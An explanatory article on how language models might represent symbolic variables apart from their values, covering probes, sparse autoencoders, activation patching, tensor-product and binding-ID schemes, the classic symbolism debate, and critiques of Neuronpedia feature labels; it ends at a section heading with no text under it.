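# How language models represent symbolic variables separately from their numerical values

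## What it means to represent a variable apart from its value

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Much of the text that such models process, from school algebra to computer programs, contains variables, which are symbols such as x or a whose value the surrounding text sets or leaves open. For example, "Let a = 7 and b = 3. Then a + b = ..." contains two variables, a and b, two values, 7 and 3, and two bindings, which link a to 7 and b to 3. A model that continues with "10" is right, but we can tell little from the answer alone about how the network produced it. The network may hold the letter, the number and the link between them in separable form, or it may have added the only two numbers in the text.

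To study whether a model represents variables separately from their values, researchers measure and alter its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. "Separately" can refer to at least four different claims about those activations, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one claim for evidence of another.

1. The model tells a letter used as a variable from a number: a and b on one side, 7 and 3 on the other.
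2. It keeps one variable distinct from another, so that the a in "a + b" counts as the same a as in "a = 7", and not as b.
3. It binds each variable to its value, 7 to a and 3 to b.
4. It computes with a variable without using a value. It can treat a + b as a sum whatever the two numbers are, or turn x + y into y + x in a text that gives x and y no values.

The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but the order isn't strict. For example, a network could rearrange *x + y* without error and still be poor at looking up what *a* stands for.

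### The example inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens. Tokens are words, parts of words or single characters. In the example, "a", "=" and "7" would typically be one token each. The model then converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. Two occurrences of the same token get the same embedding, so at this stage the model can't yet distinguish the "a" in "Let a = 7" from the "a" in "a dog".

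What happens next takes place in the residual stream, the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position and updates layer by layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write it as a running sum. With normalisation steps left out,

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

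where $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and each layer adds one contribution from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). One consequence matters for almost every experiment on variables. Layers add to the stream, so the embedding stays in it unless some layer writes the opposite vector and cancels it. Traces of a letter's spelling can therefore survive deep into the network, whatever else the network does with the letter.

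Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ is a softmax (a rescaling that makes the weights sum to one) of $q_t \cdot k_{t'}/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The head then copies content between positions in proportion to these weights. The literature calls the copied content the "value" vector, which is unrelated to the value of a variable. MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. In the example, heads could bring 7 and 3 to the last token, and an MLP there could then combine them into 10.

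In a typical language model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. If a prompt contains "a = 7" and later mentions a again, the residual stream at the first a cannot contain 7, because the 7 comes later. At the token 7, the stream can hold information linking the number to a, and at the second a, it can hold the number itself. The model therefore does not keep the value of a in a single place, and researchers who examine the wrong token may find nothing.

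### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. If the unit vector $v$ stands for "letter used as a variable" and $h$ is the activation vector at a token, then the dot product $v \cdot h$ gives the strength of that feature at the token. It should be high at a and b and near zero at 7 and 3. Researchers now mostly study directions rather than single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues require a feature to influence the model's behaviour, not just correlate with a property of the input, and they allow for curved shapes as well as straight directions.

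To look for a property chosen in advance, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the property off the activations. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Suppose the property is the value of a. A researcher generates thousands of texts like the example, with digits from 0 to 9, and records $h$ at the second a in each. The researcher then fits $W$ and the offset $b$ (unrelated to the variable b) to predict the digit from $h$, and tests the result on fresh texts. Chance is 10% if all digits are equally common. Accuracy far above chance means the digit is linearly decodable at that token and layer.

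A sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no chosen property. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary at the same time. It has two halves:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into a longer list $z$ with one entry per feature, and the ReLU function sets negative entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results up to give the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises

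$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, penalises any gap between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains a common variant that drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest entries. At the second "a" in the example, an SAE might rebuild the activation as a large amount of "single letter", a smaller amount of "assignment in mathematics" and a few other features.

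Those names are assigned afterwards. Typically a language model receives the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a label for what they share. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, mapped a dictionary of 16,384 features labelled this way and found many devoted to programming and code. Such labels should be treated with caution. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights, and in many settings the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead held parts of the SAE itself at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.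 On artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The label "variable name" on an SAE feature is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and a good reconstruction does little to confirm it.

### Decodable information and used information

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it, because later layers may never use the direction the probe found. The probe may also learn part of the task itself rather than just decode what the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check for this. They train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. If the two accuracies are close, the probe's success mostly reflects its capacity to memorise.

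*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of a model failing to use information it contained. The prompts resemble the example, with words in place of numbers. One line sets KEY1 to "apple" and a later line sets KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and the prompt ends by asking for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered correctly on only 20% of trials. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the last layer, using the trials where the model had named a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates. The probe recovered the right word 74% of the time, where chance is about 2%. A probe halfway up the network recovered it only 8% of the time, so the right word became readable only in the later layers.

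To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to change something. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run and records how the output changes. Let the first run process the example and the second run process "Let a = 9 and b = 3. Then a + b = ...". The two texts differ in one digit, and the correct answers are 10 and 12. At the second a, position $t$, and some middle layer $\ell$, the researcher sets

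$$h_\ell^t(a{=}7) \leftarrow h_\ell^t(a{=}9)$$

and lets the first run continue from there. If the model now outputs 12, the patched vector carried the value of a in a form that later layers use. A probe at the same spot could have read off the 9 just as well, but it could not have shown this.

The choice of spot decides how much such a result is worth. Patching the embedding of the digit amounts to retyping the text, and patching the final layer at the final token amounts to pasting in the answer. Both will "work" in any model that can add. Negative results have their own trap: if the output stays at 10, the last token may have fetched the 7 directly from the definition and bypassed the second a. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about amnesic probing, a related method that erases a probe's direction $w$ from the activation,

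$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and checks whether performance drops. Unchanged performance does not prove that the information was idle, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### What would count as evidence

A probe or SAE feature that responds to a and b but not to 7 and 3 does not establish that a model tells variables from numbers, because spelling alone would produce the same result. Letters and digits have different embeddings before the first layer, and a probe can succeed by memorising which tokens are letters. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes a similar point about grammar, where a probe for a word's grammatical category may only be detecting which word it is. A fairer test compares the same letter in two uses, such as the a in "Let a = 7" and the a in "a dog", or trains a probe on single letters and tests it on a word used as a variable,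 as in "Let dog = 7".

Mathematical formatting is the other simple explanation, since "Let" and "=" sit next to nearly every variable in the example. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, found that a small transformer trained on artificial code attended to markers such as LET and "=" early in training, when its accuracy was low. Accuracy rose as attention moved to the variables in the calculation. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested SAE features that seemed to mark reasoning by inserting a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text without any reasoning. Depending on the setting, 45–90% of the features activated. By the same test, a feature that represents variables should stay inactive when "Let" and "=" are inserted into a recipe.

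Spelling is an even bigger problem for the claim that a model keeps a distinct from b. Both mentions of a start from the same embedding, which the residual stream carries forward, so similar activations at those mentions, or a probe that reads "a" there, provide very little evidence for the claim. Reading the variable's identity at a token that doesn't spell it, such as 7, is stronger evidence. Another test is to reuse a letter. In "Let a = 7. In the next problem, let a = 2", two variables share one spelling, and a model that keeps variables apart still has to separate them. A probe could also pick up position instead of identity, because a comes before b in both sentences of the example. Shuffling the order removes that cue.

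The example is a poor test of binding because addition is symmetric. "Let a = 3 and b = 7" also gives 10, so a model that swapped the two bindings, or had none, would still answer correctly. The question has to be "Then a = ..." or "a − b". Even then, a model could answer "Then a = ..." correctly by reporting the first number, 7. The prompts that Karim and colleagues print ask for the first key, so the word their probe recovered might be marked only as "first" and not linked to KEY1 in particular. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests binding between names and attributes with the sequence "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Copying the latest attribute would also give "tall", so the study adds causal tests.

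Language models can also use order to bind an entity to its attribute. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which language models matched the second box in a text to the second fruit using a representation of order that ignored what the boxes and fruits were. This links a box to its fruit by position in the list rather than by name. The best evidence for binding is an intervention that leaves both numbers in the text, swaps only whatever marks them as belonging to a and to b, and makes the model answer 3, which is b's number in the text, when the prompt asks for a. One candidate for this mark is the binding ID, a vector component that a name and its attribute share.

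Computing with variables that have no values is the strictest test. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) restates the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's requirement that an operation on a variable must perform the same transformation whatever value the variable holds. A model that simplifies x + y − x to y may only be recalling the answer, since that expression is common in textbooks. Renaming the variables helps test for recall. *Alpha-equivalence* means that consistently swapping interchangeable symbols leaves the meaning unchanged, and *Names Don't Matter* (2026) concludes that a model which handles such symbols properly should give consistent outputs under every renaming. *Attention as Binding* (2025) would go further and withhold some combinations of role and filler from training (a role is a place in a structure, such as "first term of the sum", and a filler is what occupies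 it).

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran the renaming test on 18 models with 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest. One version replaced the letters with misleading names, such as "surfacearea" for a volume. Accuracy fell only slightly with misleading or garbled names and barely changed with descriptive ones, while rewriting the problem's setting lowered it far more. The small losses with garbled names are hard to explain by pure recall of familiar strings, but they are evidence only about the models' answers. A model could still reach those answers by trying out numbers internally. Ruling this out requires finding the activations that represent the operation and showing that they play the same role when the values change or are missing.

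## What theory requires of a network that binds variables

Decades before anyone trained a large language model, philosophers and psychologists were arguing about what a neural network would need to handle variables. Their subject was the human mind, but they proposed several concrete ways a network could store "a = 7, b = 3", and these make different predictions about a language model's activations.

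### The case for symbols

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argues that connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with neural networks, fails to account for the systematicity of thought. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", whereas someone memorising a phrase book could learn one sentence without the other. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation, the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can build one can build the other. By the same reasoning, a system that can represent "a = 7, b = 3" should also be able to represent "a = 3, b = 7".

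On their account, a complex representation must have parts that are themselves representations, and mental processes must respond to how the parts fit together. For example, one rule takes any expression of the form P&Q and produces P, whether P is a single letter or a long formula. The structure must also cause the behaviour, so a system that contains structured expressions but runs without regard to their structure doesn't meet this requirement. This is close to the modern distinction between information a probe can decode and information a model uses.

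Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The network produces the right inference, but the node labelled "A&B" has no parts, and the network would run identically with any other labels. Likewise, an SAE feature that researchers label "a = 7" need not contain a part that stands for the variable a.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also consider a network with one feature for each pairing of a word and a role, such as "John-subject" or "Mary-object". Such features distinguish "a = 7, b = 3" from "a = 3, b = 7", since the two texts activate different pairs. But with 26 letters and the whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model would need 26,000 of them, more than the 16,384 features in the dictionary that Hussein and colleagues mapped. Another problem is that nothing connects "a = 7" to "a = 3" or to "b = 7", so a network could have one and lack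 the others. Pairs are also too coarse for longer texts. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a set containing "John-agent", "loves", "Mary-patient", "Bill-agent", "hates" and "Sally-patient" doesn't show who loves whom. Similarly, when a text uses the same letter in two algebra problems, the features "a = 7" and "a = 2" don't show which problem each value belongs to, and adding the problem number to every feature multiplies the count again.

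*The Algebraic Mind* (Gary Marcus, 2001) argues that learning a rule requires variables, a way to bind them to particular items, and operations defined over the variables. A rule such as "repeat the input" holds for every x, so a person who has grasped it can apply it to an item they have never seen. A simple network with one input unit and one output unit per letter, trained to repeat the letters a to m, learns thirteen separate associations instead of the rule. The input unit for z stays off throughout, so training never adjusts the connections from it, and nothing leads the network to output z when given z.

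### The connectionist reply

Connectionists answered that networks can hold structure too. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) objected that the critique assumes connectionists don't use structured representations, when several connectionists had already tried to build them into networks. More models followed, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several that their designers or others had put forward as answers, but says it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

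The difficulty arose partly because Fodor and Pylyshyn had already conceded that a network can implement a symbol system, since one can build a Turing machine out of network units. *Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma: a network theory that fails to explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing symbols is no alternative to symbols. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace symbols in the theory of mind. It is a much smaller problem for researchers studying language models, who can treat evidence that a trained network implements variables as simply a finding.

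### Binding by tensor product

One of the models on offer was the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published in 1990. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In "a = 7, b = 3" the fillers are 7 and 3, and the roles are "value of a" and "value of b". Each filler has a vector $f_i$ and each role has a vector $r_i$. To bind a filler to its role, one takes their outer product, which is a matrix containing every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. To represent the whole structure, one adds the matrices:

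$$T=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i=\sum_i f_i r_i^\top .$$

Small vectors are enough to see how this works. Let a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), 7 = (2, 1) and 3 = (1, 3). A plain sum of the four vectors gives

$$(1,0)+(0,1)+(2,1)+(1,3)=(4,5).$$

The text "a = 3, b = 7" contains the same four items, so its sum is also (4, 5), and no later layer could tell the two texts apart. With outer products, "a = 7, b = 3" becomes

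$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},$$

while "a = 3, b = 7" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

To look up a variable, one multiplies the matrix by a vector for its role, an operation called unbinding. Unbinding the first matrix with a gives

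$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the vector for 7. Unbinding with b returns (1, 3), the vector for 3.

The role vectors in this example are perpendicular, which makes the matrix easy to read: its left column is the value of a and its right column is the value of b. Suppose instead that b = (1, 1). The matrix for "a = 7, b = 3" is then

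$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by a gives (3, 4), a mixture of 7 and 3. The remedy is a separate unbinding vector $u_a$, chosen so that $a\cdot u_a=1$ and $b\cdot u_a=0$. Here $u_a=(1,-1)$, and multiplying by it returns (2, 1) again. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional role vectors therefore allow exact unbinding for two variables at most, although McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that unbinding can remain quite accurate beyond that limit.

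The tensor product also allows the sort of operation that Marcus wanted. Multiplying the matrix for "a = 7, b = 3" in the original example on the right by

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

exchanges its columns and gives exactly the matrix for "a = 3, b = 7". The same multiplication exchanges the values of a and b whatever they are. If the roles are "first term" and "second term" and the fillers are the symbols x and y, it turns x + y into y + x, and neither symbol needs a value.

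One drawback is size, since a filler vector and a role vector with 100 entries each produce a matrix with 10,000. The residual stream is also a vector, not a matrix, so McCoy and colleagues allow a further step, $h=W\,\mathrm{vec}(T)+c$, where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the matrix entries in one column, $W$ stretches, rotates or compresses the result, and $c$ is an offset. After this step, the separate columns of $T$ may no longer be visible in the activations, but a linear operation can still recover them if $W$ has not destroyed the information.

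Written out this way, a tensor product is a sum with one vector per pair, like a sum of pair features. But a network that uses pair features has to learn the vector for "a = 7" separately from all the others, while in a tensor product the vectors for a and 7 determine it. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by fitting a tensor product to a network's activations on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject. The fit still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject, which is hard to explain if each pair has its own unrelated vector.

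### Spreading a binding over positions

A tensor product packs a whole structure into one vector. A transformer has less need to do this because its attention heads can fetch information from earlier tokens. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares this to memory addressing in a conventional computer, where a program retrieves an item by its address.

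In the running example, the model could use the variable's name as the address. An early attention head copies the letter a to the token 7 and the letter b to the token 3. When a appears again, a later head uses it as a query, finds the copied letter that matches, and retrieves the content at that letter's position. With the same vectors as before, the query a scores $a\cdot a=1$ at the token 7 and $a\cdot b=0$ at the token 3.

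This lookup is closely related to unbinding. If the head weighted each position by its raw score, with no softmax, its output would be

$$\sum_i f_i\,(r_i\cdot q)=\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big)q ,$$

where $f_i$ is the content at position $i$, $r_i$ is the key there, and $q$ is the query. The right-hand side is the matrix $T$ times the query, so the head would perform the unbinding without the network ever having stored $T$. The softmax changes the numbers. Scores of 1 and 0 turn into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which would return a blend of 7 and 3. If the model scales the query up by ten, the weight on 7 rises to 0.99995.

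Instead of using the name as the address, the model could add an arbitrary tag $t_1$ to both the a and the 7, and another tag $t_2$ to both the b and the 3. At a later mention of a, the model would then copy $t_1$ from the earlier a and use it to find the 7. This is the idea behind binding IDs, and interventions on pretrained models provide evidence for them. Adding tags works here, although the plain sum above failed, because $7+t_1$ and $3+t_2$ sit at different tokens. If a head summed all four positions into one vector, the result would be the same for "a = 7, b = 3" and "a = 3, b = 7", and the binding would be lost again.

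### A transformer built by hand

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) designed a transformer and set its weights themselves to show that attention can bind variables. They present this work as a response to the doubts of Fodor, Pylyshyn and Marcus. The task is to continue a pattern of meaningless symbols after one example. In their main case, the example turns "B C V D E" into "D E V B C", and the network must then turn "F G V J K L" into "J K L V F G". The template turns *x V y* into *y V x*, where *x* and *y* are variables that can stand for strings of any length.

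The network first labels every symbol in the prompt. V recurs in the new input, so it is a fixed separator. "B C" and "D E" each appear on both sides of the example, so they are values of variables. The network then labels "F G" as the new value of *x* and "J K L" as the new value of *y*. To write its answer, it needs two operations. One continues the current string, for example by writing K after J. This resembles what induction heads do in trained models, where these attention heads find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy what followed it. The other operation starts a new string. It finds which variable comes next in the example's template, then finds that variable's value in the new input. This is more abstract, because the network has to follow the variable in the example and the symbols in the new input.

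Smolensky and colleagues write these operations as rules that each consist of a condition and an action, and they translate each rule into a transformer layer. The match between query and key tests the condition, and the vector that attention copies back carries out the action. For "a = 7, b = 3", a rule in this style could be

$$\text{if } \mathrm{name}[n]=\mathrm{symbol}[N],\ \text{then } \mathrm{value}[N]:=\mathrm{symbol}[n].$$

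Here $N$ is the position that the layer updates and $n$ is the position it reads from. If an earlier rule has stored the name a at the token 7, this rule writes 7 into the value slot of any later a. The rule isn't specific to any letter or number, so it applies to all of them. The slots are subspaces of the residual stream, and the researchers point out that storing values in slots is a special case of the tensor product in which each role vector has a single nonzero entry. Their network therefore uses tensor products within each position and address matching between positions.

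They also prove that their rule language can express any computable function. But they say they study what transformers can compute, not what transformers learn through training. Unlike ordinary language models, their network has no MLP layers, its attention requires exact matches, and some blocks of layers can repeat until nothing changes. It also carries its whole internal state from one output position to the next, whereas a language model feeds back only the token it has just produced.

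Tests of trained networks on the same kind of task show that an architecture can be capable of binding variables and still fall far short of learning to do it. In September and October 2024, Smolensky and colleagues gave twelve language models 100 prompts each, built from random two-letter symbols. GPT-4 did best, with 75%. Those models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The team also trained small networks from scratch on about 280,000 prompts, and those results bear more directly on Marcus's argument. An attention-only transformer solved 99.9% of new prompts of a familiar kind and 71% of those with longer strings than any in training. It solved only 0.7% when the prompts used capital-letter symbols, which had appeared in training only in a trivial copying exercise, and none of the six architectures tested got above 1.4%. These networks had mostly learned to rearrange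 particular symbols, much like the network that can repeat a to m but not z.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues draw a different lesson from the success of neural networks. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level of explanation, which concerns what problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level, which concerns the representations and steps it uses to solve it. They argue that symbolic systems describe the problems well, and that neural networks increasingly explain how minds solve them. They note that language models produce novel combinations and can learn new tasks from a few examples, abilities that researchers used to cite as evidence of symbols in the human mind. If networks without built-in symbols have the same abilities, the behaviour alone can't establish that a system uses symbols internally.

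They leave open whether networks have symbols. A network might implement a traditional symbol system or be so different that talk of symbols is useless, and they think the truth is probably in between. They also point out that language models learn from text that symbolic systems generate, including code and mathematics, so one would expect the models to approximate symbolic behaviour in any case. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which McCoy also co-wrote, argues that networks often do contain symbolic structure in the form of tensor products.

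### What each scheme predicts

The schemes differ in what researchers should find in a model's activations on "Let a = 7 and b = 3". The table assumes that the model uses only one scheme.

| Scheme | Probes | SAE features | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum in one vector | Recover 7 and 3, but not which one belongs to a | One each for a, b, 7 and 3, the same after a swap of the values | The vector from "a = 3, b = 7" changes nothing |
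| Pair features in one vector | Recover the value of a | One for each pair, such as "a = 7" | Replacing "a = 7" with "a = 3" changes only a, and each pair needs its own direction |
| Tensor product in one vector | Recover the value of a, using a's unbinding vector | Probably one for each pair, with directions that follow a common pattern | Researchers can compute the right change even for a pair they left out of the fit |
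| Shared tag across positions | At the token 7, recover the tag but not necessarily the letter | One for each tag, active on both the name and the number | Exchanging the tags on 7 and 3 exchanges the answers |
| Copied name across positions | At the token 7, recover the letter a | One for "belongs to a", active on any number | Exchanging the copied names exchanges the answers |

A successful linear probe rules out very little, because probes should work whether the model uses a tensor product or pair features. Zhang and McCoy (2026) show in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a linear probe and an unbinding are the same kind of operation, which is why probes should work on a tensor product. The two schemes differ on combinations missing from the data. With a tensor product, but not with pair features, researchers can calculate the vector for "a = 7" from the vectors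 for 7 with b and for other numbers with a. They can then patch in the result to see whether the model answers 7.

Standard SAEs have trouble with the same distinction because they can only add directions, and no sum of a fixed "a" direction and a fixed "7" direction equals their outer product. An SAE would therefore tend to learn a single feature for "a = 7", even if the model builds the pair out of reusable parts. Those parts would show up in how the features relate to one another. For example, if the vector for "a = 5" is halfway between those for "a = 4" and "a = 6", then under a tensor product the vector for "b = 5" should be halfway between those for "b = 4" and "b = 6".

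Researchers can test whether a model stores the bindings in one vector or across positions by patching the full stop in "Let a = 7 and b = 3." They replace its vector with the full stop's vector from "Let a = 3 and b = 7." and then ask for a. If the model has collected both bindings at the full stop and later layers read them from there, it should answer 3. If later heads read from the number positions instead, it should still answer 7.

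To tell a shared tag from a copied name, researchers need a second text with different letters, such as "Let c = 9 and d = 4". They can replace the vector at the 7 in the original text with the vector at the 9, then ask for a. If the model uses tags and gives the first pair in each text the same one, the 9 carries the same tag as the 7 did, so the model should answer 9. If the model copies names, the 9 carries the letter c, so the query for a finds no match and the lookup should fail.

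## Sparse autoencoder features that respond to variables and numbers

Some published SAE dictionaries contain features labelled "variable x". Neuronpedia, a public website, shows each one with its label, the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes. Whether such a feature is direct evidence that a model represents a variable separately from its value depends on how the label was produced and what else activates the feature.

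### How a feature gets its label

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) outlines the standard procedure, in which a second language model labels a feature by summarising passages that activate it. This labelling model may receive very little information. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method, which adapts an OpenAI procedure for explaining neurons, gives it tokens paired with the feature's activation on each. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* method, which produced one "variable x" label, gives it 24 tokens around the point of highest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

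Neuronpedia acknowledges that automatic labelling often gets a feature wrong. One cause is the choice of examples. Suppose a feature responds strongly to x in algebra and at half strength to every letter and digit in technical writing. Its strongest passages all contain an x, so a labelling model given only those will probably write "variable x". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer transformer, reports that many single neurons seemed to respond to one thing until the researchers looked at weaker activations. They therefore split the range from zero to the maximum into eleven equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Even for SAE features, examples in the higher intervals fitted their interpretations better than those in the lower ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise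 reports that labels based on examples from the whole range scored significantly better than those based on the top examples.

A label can be too narrow, so that it misses texts on which the feature is active, or too broad, so that it covers texts on which the feature is silent. EleutherAI, a research group that develops labelling software, describes both errors. One of the scoring methods on Neuronpedia checks for them with 100 passages that activate the feature, taken evenly from ten levels of strength, and 100 that don't. A judge model uses the label to predict which are which, and the score is

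$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P}+\frac{TN}{N}\right),$$

where $TP/P$ is the share of active passages that the judge gets right and $TN/N$ is the same share for inactive passages.

A label can score well here even if it is much too broad. If a feature is active only on x as a variable but is labelled "mathematics", the judge would recognise all 100 active passages. If the 100 inactive passages are random web text, perhaps five contain mathematics, and the judge would get the other 95 right, for a score of 0.975. To expose the mistake, the test would need inactive passages with a k or a 7 in an equation.

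### Five features and their labels

Feature 10283 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has three labels on Neuronpedia. One is "variable x". Another covers symbols or terms related to mathematical or programming functions. The third covers any number that begins with 1 and isolated single letters, especially those used as variables in mathematics.

The feature comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features. Each transcoder feature therefore represents one part of the layer's computation.

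The label "variable x" can't fully describe feature 10283. The feature is active on 5.8% of the tokens in Neuronpedia's sample, and the letter x is far less common than that, even in text with plenty of code and mathematics. About 13 of the transcoder's 16,384 features are active on an average token, so an average feature is active on only 0.08% of tokens, and feature 10283 is active about 70 times as often. The output tokens it promotes most, such as "AxisAlignment" and the Italian "disambiguazione", don't help to identify it. If the label that includes numbers is right, then 1, 10 and 15 activate the feature as well as letters, which counts against the claim that the model distinguishes variables from numbers, though this evidence comes from only one direction.

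Feature 28833 in layer 21 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning text, looks more specific. It is active on 0.45% of tokens. Neuronpedia labels it "mathematical formulas involving the variable x" and lists no score for the label, but x is not among the ten tokens the feature promotes most. The top tokens are "_i", "i", "[i" and "(i", followed by "j" and "_j". The letters i and j usually serve as indices, as in $x_i$ or a program's loop.

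At least two explanations would reconcile this with the label. The feature may detect the letter x in formulas and raise the probability that a subscript follows, in which case the label is roughly right about what activates it. Or it may detect a kind of notation, activating wherever an index is likely to come next, after y or an array name as much as after x, and the labelling model's description mentions x because $x_i$ is so common. Neither explanation would show that the model keeps one variable distinct from another.

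Feature 19688 in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B has three labels on Neuronpedia, all produced by the same method, but they differ depending on which model wrote them. GPT-4o mini described mathematical symbols and variables in equations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described subscripts such as "_n", "_q" and "_i", along with coordinates such as ".x", and GPT-5 similarly described variables with indexed components. If the two narrower labels are right, the feature responds to a position in the notation that different letters can fill, rather than to one particular letter. That would be a small step towards representing a role separately from its filler. The feature would separate variables from numbers only if it does not activate on the 1 in $x_1$, and the labels don't show whether it does.

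Feature 881 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has two labels, and both are probably wrong. One is "variables in code snippets", and the other refers to occurrences of the word "variable". According to Neuronpedia, the SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer, so the feature can't distinguish a letter in code from the same letter in prose. The token it promotes most is " var", with a strength of 3.27 against 1.42 for the next one. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so a feature that detects " var" would also promote " var". The feature most likely detects this keyword, which declares variables in JavaScript, and the labelling models described the surrounding code instead. If so, the feature supports none of the four claims.

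Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, then looked for features that differed between the two groups. For one of these, feature 15968, the strongest tokens averaged over 50 examples were "matrix", "rows", "theta", "(x" and digits. They describe it as a mathematics feature. Because it responds to theta, x and digits alike, it doesn't support the claim that the model distinguishes variables from numbers. They don't claim that it has a causal role in the model's reasoning. Their controls also suggest that it stood out because high-reward solutions were more often complete. Three simple cues (length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed answer) were enough to separate the groups fairly well.

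These features could support the claim that a model tells variables from numbers, but only if further tests rule out spelling and mathematical context as explanations. None of the labels describes anything that would support the other three claims.

### Splitting and absorption

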